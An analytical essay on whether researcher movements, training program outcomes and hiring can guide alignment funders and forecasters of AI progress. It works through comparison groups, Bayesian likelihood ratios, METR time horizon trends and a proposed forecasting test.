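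In a survey MATS released in 2024, about 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment, either for an organization or independently, and one was working on AI capabilities. MATS later checked the online profiles of alumni who had finished before 2025 and found that about 80% were working in safety and about 10% on capabilities. The capabilities share may be higher in the second count because people who had left safety were less likely to answer the survey. But the second count also covered more recent groups and may have used a broader definition.

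Neither figure shows how many researchers the program added, because the MATS figures, like those of most alignment programs, have no comparison group. In the NIH program, 69% of trainees went into research, but so did 46% of rejected applicants, so the first percentage alone would have overstated the program's effect. Suppose an alignment program costs $50,000 a place and 80% of its alumni work in safety. It has spent $62,500 for each alumnus in the field. But if 60% of similar applicants it rejected also work in safety, it has added only 20 researchers for every 100 places, at $250,000 each.

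The program may still have helped the other 60 by making them better researchers or getting them started sooner. Some rejected applicants may also have attended a rival program, and the comparison would then measure only how much better the program is than the alternatives. Even so, following up with rejected applicants would take little work, since the program already has their names and application materials.

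The need for such data is growing because training programs expected to graduate several times as many people in 2026 as worked in technical safety research in 2025. Unless the field creates jobs very quickly, many graduates will have to work elsewhere.

People in the field disagree about whether alumni who go into capability work are a loss. On one view, donors have paid to train people who now speed up the technology the donors are worried about. The training may have made the move possible, since companies that build models can use the same engineering skills. On the other view, many of these people would have joined AI companies anyway, and those who know the risks may do some good there. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked on making models more capable before his resignation from Anthropic drew much attention to safety.

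A comparison group would help settle part of this dispute. If 10% of alumni work on capabilities but 25% of similar rejected applicants do, the program has kept people out of such work. If only 2% of the rejected applicants do, it has probably pushed people into it. If the program adds 20 safety researchers and 8 capability researchers for every 100 places, it does more good than harm as long as the average capability researcher does less than 2.5 times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. People who disagree about that ratio will still disagree about the program. Some would also dispute the categories, because making a model follow instructions more reliably can both count as safety research and improve the product.

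### A decision rule for alignment funders

A funder choosing between topics can estimate the gain from each grant as follows:

gain = (R − R₀) × quality × origin × value of one more researcher

R is the proportion of grant recipients who are still working on the topic three years later. R₀ is the same proportion among similar applicants who did not get a grant. R − R₀ is the average number of researchers each grant adds.

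Quality is the expected output of the people funded, compared with a typical researcher's. Expert reviews can help estimate it. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better review scores tended to have better results, even after adjusting for applicants' past records. Reviews of safety research may be less reliable, since experts in the field often disagree about which proposals are best.

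Origin adjusts for the field people come from. It should be below 1 if researchers come from a distant field and need time to learn, or if they leave other useful safety research. The value of one more researcher depends on how important the topic is and how many people already work on it.

The number of applicants determines how many grants the funder can make before having to accept weaker candidates. It isn't in the formula because having more applicants doesn't make any one grant more useful.

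All the numbers in this example are invented. The two topics are equally important, so the value of one more researcher on a topic depends only on how many already work on it, with λ = 0.75.

| | Popular topic | Neglected topic |
|---|---|---|
| Current researchers | 256 | 16 |
| Applicants | 600 | 60 |
| Applicants good enough to fund | 120 | 24 |
| Still there after three years, with a grant (R) | 80% | 50% |
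| Still there after three years, without one (R₀) | 60% | 10% |
| Quality | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Origin | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Value of one more researcher | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gain per grant | 0.042 | 0.144 |
| Cost per grant | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Gain per $1 million | 0.7 | 1.6 |

A dollar spent on the neglected topic does more than twice as much good as one spent on the popular topic, even though each place costs more because the applicants come from a distant field and need more teaching. The popular topic has ten times as many applicants, and they are better and more likely to stay, but most of them would have stayed without a grant, and some left other safety research to come.

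A funder with $3 million should therefore support all 24 good applicants in the neglected topic, for $2.16 million, and spend the remaining $840,000 on 14 people in the popular one. Funding a 25th person in the neglected topic would require lowering the standard. If the popular topic were more than about 2.3 times as important as the neglected one, the funder should start with the popular topic.

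The answer depends heavily on R₀, which alignment programs rarely measure. Suppose the neglected topic's figures come from an earlier round in which 10 of 20 people with grants stayed, and 2 of 20 people without grants did. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be as small as 14 percentage points. That would reduce the gain per $1 million to about 0.6, slightly less than in the popular topic. A funder could get better figures by drawing lots among applicants close to the cutoff and tracking both winners and losers.

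A funder can also use R₀ to interpret a sudden inflow. Suppose applications to the neglected topic triple the next year. If R₀ is still 10%, people want to do the work but can't afford to without a grant, and the funder should pay for more places. If R₀ has risen to 40%, because companies or universities have started hiring, the gain per $1 million falls to 0.4 and the money would do more good in the popular topic.

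## How a forecaster could use the signal

When many researchers move into a topic, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much to raise the estimated chance that the topic will succeed. The forecaster needs to know how often such inflows come before successes and how often they come before failures.

### How much an inflow should change a forecast

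Suppose, with invented rates, that 20% of research topics take off. Of the topics that take off, 60% have an inflow beforehand, and 20% of the rest also have an inflow. Out of 1,000 topics, 200 take off, 120 of them after an inflow. Another 160 have an inflow but don't take off. A topic with an inflow therefore has a 120/280 chance of taking off, or 43%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

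odds after the inflow = odds before × (share of successes with an inflow / share of failures with an inflow)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 60/20, or 3. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, which is again a probability of 43%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean the inflow carries no information.

Breakthroughs are rarer, so a forecaster who sees the same signal should be much less confident that one will follow. If 2% of topics produce a breakthrough and the other rates stay the same, an inflow raises the chance to only about 6%.

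| | Topic takes off | Topic produces a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the flow | 20% | 2% |
| After an inflow | 43% | 6% |
| After no inflow | 11% | 1% |

The forecaster will usually know more than the base rate, and some of what they know will overlap with the information in the inflow. Suppose a topic's papers are already growing quickly, and that trend alone gives it a 40% chance of taking off. Among topics growing this fast, inflows might precede 80% of those that take off and 64% of those that don't, because growing topics attract people anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so the inflow raises the chance from 40% to about 45%.

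Counting the same evidence twice is another easy mistake. A forecaster who sees job advertisements and then the resulting hires might apply a likelihood ratio of 3 to each and go from 20% to 69%. If the hires only filled the advertised jobs, the forecaster should have applied the ratio once and stayed at 43%.

Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for talent flow in AI, and a ratio measured on old data may not hold in later years. Klavans and colleagues' forecasts for computer vision and language had a ratio of about 12, but the similar model in CSET's Map of Science seems to have had a ratio of little more than 1 in use. Neither model used counts of researchers.

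### Lead times and the pace of AI

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they complete in half of attempts, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a five-year doctorate would span about 17 doublings, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to more than a thousand years of a person's work. That is a good reason not to extend the trend so far, but also a reason to doubt that a student choosing a doctorate now can tell what the field will need when they finish.

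| Interval | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end of a five-year doctorate | 60 | 17 |
| Last Census data on moves to industry to publication of the study | About 50 | 14 |
| AlexNet to the rise in AI authors | About 36 | 10 |
| Founding of Anthropic to its first public model | About 24 | 7 |
| Meta's hiring in 2025 to third place on the Intelligence Index | 14 to 15 | 4 |

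The pace has changed before. In March 2025, a METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even at that rate, a doctorate would span nearly nine doublings.

The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

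AI may progress more slowly on companies' own work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters should therefore decide whether they are predicting benchmark results or useful work before deciding how much warning they need.

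Moves between companies become public fast enough to help a forecaster, since researchers often announce them the same day. New companies are also announced quickly enough, although it can take years to learn whether a founder was right. Job advertisements can appear even earlier than moves, because companies advertise before they hire. An advertisement reflects the employer's plans, which is useful if extra researchers speed up the work, but it doesn't show that anyone with private information has judged the science and chosen to join.

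Reassignments within a company can be fast too, and counts of people by employer miss them. In spring 2026 Meta moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that makes training data, according to FutureSearch's *What happens when a big tech firm re-assigns thousands of engineers*. The transfers were involuntary, so they are evidence of Meta's priorities, not of what the engineers thought was promising.

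Enrolment, doctoral graduations, first papers and official statistics are mostly too slow to help predict the next model, but they could help forecast the supply of researchers in 2030.

Even a fast flow of researchers is hard to check against a noisy measure of AI progress. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval covers about three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the latest rate. If a group of hires brought an advance forward by three months, a forecaster could not detect the change from a single measurement like this.

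### Other signals

Forecasters have to weigh talent flow against the signals they already use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares several of these signals in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Expert surveys are easy to run, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Forecasts based on compute have a better record. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made early forecasts by estimating when computers would match the processing power of the brain. In the project's view, those forecasts have held up well compared with what most people expected at the time. That view partly reflects hindsight, since few people remember the compute forecasts that failed.

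Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and the total was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the size of the world economy. The project gives this method some weight, but notes that earlier fast-growing industries all levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue corresponds to a given technical ability.

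The project relied most on benchmark trends, specifically METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) still considered them the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. By August, they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, because it was unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

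These signals have at least been tested against some predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the project's April 2025 scenario, AI 2027, and compared some of its misses with those of a separate forecasting survey. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in the table, tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
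|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark, AI 2027 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Coding benchmark, survey | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, AI 2027 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion, AI 2027 | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. The grading also shows that vague forecasts are hard to score. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the 2025 forecast but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had mistakenly published.

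Talent flow doesn't have a record comparable to that of compute and benchmark trends. For now, a forecaster should start with those trends and use moves by researchers and students to adjust the forecast, mainly on questions the trends don't cover, such as which company is starting work on a new problem.

### Forecasts with researcher numbers in them

Some recent AI forecasts do use researcher numbers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. The amount of research done at any moment is:

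research = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so raising f from 50% to 75% has the same effect as doubling the staff.

With values in the middle of the model's assumed ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 16%, while a year of compute growth, assumed to be 2.6-fold, nearly doubles it. If a forecaster learns that staff grew by 50% in a year instead of the expected 100%, research output would be about 6% lower than expected, too little to move the 2032 forecast much.

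That conclusion depends on α, which is an educated guess. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, the same hiring shortfall would reduce progress by about 15%, provided that AI speeds up every researcher equally. So even the forecasters who include labour disagree by more than a factor of two about how much a hiring surprise affects progress.

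Neither calculation shows that hiring data improves a forecast, because the forecaster assumes the future staff numbers and the result follows from the equation. METR's model would be hard to test against past data because its main effect, the automation of AI research, was minimal before 2025.

The AI Futures Model also includes human labour, and assumes that limited recruiting could slow progress. But hiring had little to do with its developers' largest recent change of mind. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The finding surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* says that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave an AI-driven acceleration this large under a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace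 all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows its development.

A count of researchers would not have revealed this acceleration, because the human workforce was still growing at roughly its old rate (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

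The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after allowing for the extra compute a company would buy to keep faster researchers busy. If so, purchases of compute would have been a better warning than hiring or measures of AI assistance.

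### Questions about who will leave

Questions about staff moves on forecasting sites have mostly been about whether someone would leave, not what a departure would predict. *How many people will step down of OpenAI's Executives* (quinoa, 2024) opened on Metaculus on 26 September 2024 and covered departures from OpenAI's leadership over the next two weeks. It attracted 21 forecasters, but Metaculus annulled it, so none of them received a score.

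A question on the play-money site Manifold, *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, had a better design. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees signed a letter threatening to leave. When the letter leaked, 505 of about 770 employees had signed it. The question was how many of the other 265 would still work there a year later. At one point traders gave a 52% chance that at least 80% would stay. This could test whether people can predict turnover, but testing whether turnover predicts progress would require a second question about OpenAI's models.

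Real-money markets are open on whether individual employees will leave their companies. Struct's *Will Conrad Kramer leave OpenAI by December 31, 2026?* shows 106 traders and less than $5,000 in bets. Accrue's *Will Ari Weinstein leave OpenAI by December 31, 2026?* had about $11,000 in total trading, but only $1 on the latest day recorded. Prices in markets this small can reflect the opinions of one or two people, one of whom may be a friend of the employee.

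FutureSearch linked staffing to progress when it predicted, after Meta reassigned engineers, that the company would lose many employees and not catch up much with the leading models. Meta then rose from third place on the Intelligence Index in September 2026 to a tie for second in mid-October, which counts against the second prediction. One case can't settle whether unhappy staff are a bad sign, but more forecasts of this kind would be worth collecting.

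### What happens when people watch the signal

Companies have reasons to hide or distort a signal that competitors and investors follow.

Secrecy is the simplest way for a company to weaken this signal. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to unusually good evidence, including staffing data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. A company with the same aim could also stop listing authors on its papers or ask new staff not to announce what they will work on. Outsiders would then see fewer moves in the areas where the company had most to hide.

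Private information can also come out faster through bets than through job changes. In December 2025, several accounts on the prediction site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 together, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The bettors may have been lucky or well informed about public rumours. But Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that OpenAI later fired an employee for allegedly using confidential information to bet on such sites, so this source may disappear too.

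Hiring for show would also weaken the signal. A company preparing to sell shares could recruit a famous researcher mainly to impress investors, or advertise jobs it doesn't intend to fill in a fashionable area. In the invented example, inflows came before 20% of failures. If show hiring raised that share to 40%, an inflow would lift the chance of success from 20% to 27%, rather than to 43%. At 60%, an inflow wouldn't change the forecast.

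Herding makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose two researchers join a start-up after seeing its unpublished results, and eight more join because the first two did. If each independent move has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the forecaster should count only the first two moves and raise a 20% chance to 36%. Treating all ten as independent would raise it to 94%. The order of arrival helps a little in identifying independent moves, because the first people to move can't have been following the others, though they may have followed a rumour.

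Funders and students who act on the signal can also cause the growth it predicts. If a reported inflow attracts grants and more students, the topic will produce more papers, so inflows will seem to predict papers better every year. Over the same period, they could become worse at predicting breakthroughs, because more of the people arriving would have no special knowledge of the topic.

Benchmarks have a similar weakness. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, and that AI companies were already training their models to do such tasks. A company could improve its position on the plot by focusing on a few of them. Evaluators can respond by writing new tasks and keeping them secret, but nobody can swap the leading researchers for a new set.

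### A fair test

A useful test would begin with a fixed list, for example 200 AI topics and 30 companies. The organizers should draw the topics at random from a map of research, or they will pick ones that are already famous. The company list should include start-ups that well-known researchers have declined to join, where this is known.

At the end of each quarter, the organizers would record the number of new entrants to each topic, split into beginners and established researchers, and the number of arrivals and departures at each company. They need to record arrivals and departures separately because comparing staff lists from the start and end of a quarter could miss people who joined and left in between. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, left Meta less than a month after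 joining.

A forecaster should also save the data as it stood on the day of each forecast. Klavans and colleagues' first map of science included 2.17 million papers from 2012, but later additions to the database raised the total to 2.42 million, about 11% more. A test that reconstructs old flows from today's database would use information that nobody had at the time.

Everyone would have to agree on the outcomes before the first forecast:

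- A topic takes off if its share of all papers grows by at least 8% a year for three years.
- A company gains ground if its best public model is closer to the leader after 12 months, on the same version of the same test.
- A breakthrough happens if someone solves a problem or reaches a score on a list written in advance.

Companies that close and topics that disappear stay in the test and count as failures. A named judge should settle unclear cases under written rules, because dropping questions that are hard to settle could remove the most informative ones.

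For each case, a forecaster would make one forecast from the past trend alone and another that also uses the talent flow. A simple way to compare them is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the invented example, giving every topic a 20% chance scores 0.160. Forecasting 43% or 11% depending on the inflow scores 0.140, which is about 13% better. For breakthroughs, the score improves by only about 2%, from 0.0196 to 0.0192.

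The baseline has to be good, because a topic's past predicts most of its future. Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023), in *What's next?*, studied 125 mostly biomedical topics and found a correlation of 0.95 between a topic's share of papers and its share five years earlier. Their models correctly predicted whether a topic would rise or fall 88% of the time, compared with 70% for the baseline, which was high because most of the topics rose. The models removed more than half of the baseline's errors by using signals such as patents and the ratio of review articles to original research. Declining topics had an excess of reviews. A flow of researchers should have to improve on these easily collected signals as well as on the trend.

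With 200 topics and a 20% base rate, about 40 would take off, which is enough to tell a useful inflow signal from a useless one if the difference is as large as in the example. But a 2% base rate for breakthroughs would produce only about four. If 20% of all topics have an inflow, at least two of those four would follow one about 18% of the time even if inflows had no predictive value, so the breakthrough part of the test would need many more topics or years. Repeating the forecast every quarter doesn't solve this, because four forecasts about the same company in one year mostly share the same outcome.

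The organizers should keep the forecasts sealed until the results are in, so that investors and funders can't act on them and change what happens. If they began recording in January 2027, they could score the first company forecasts in spring 2028. The first topic results would come in 2030, about ten doublings later at METR's latest rate, and by then the relationship between researchers and progress might have changed. They should therefore publish the company results without waiting for the topic results.
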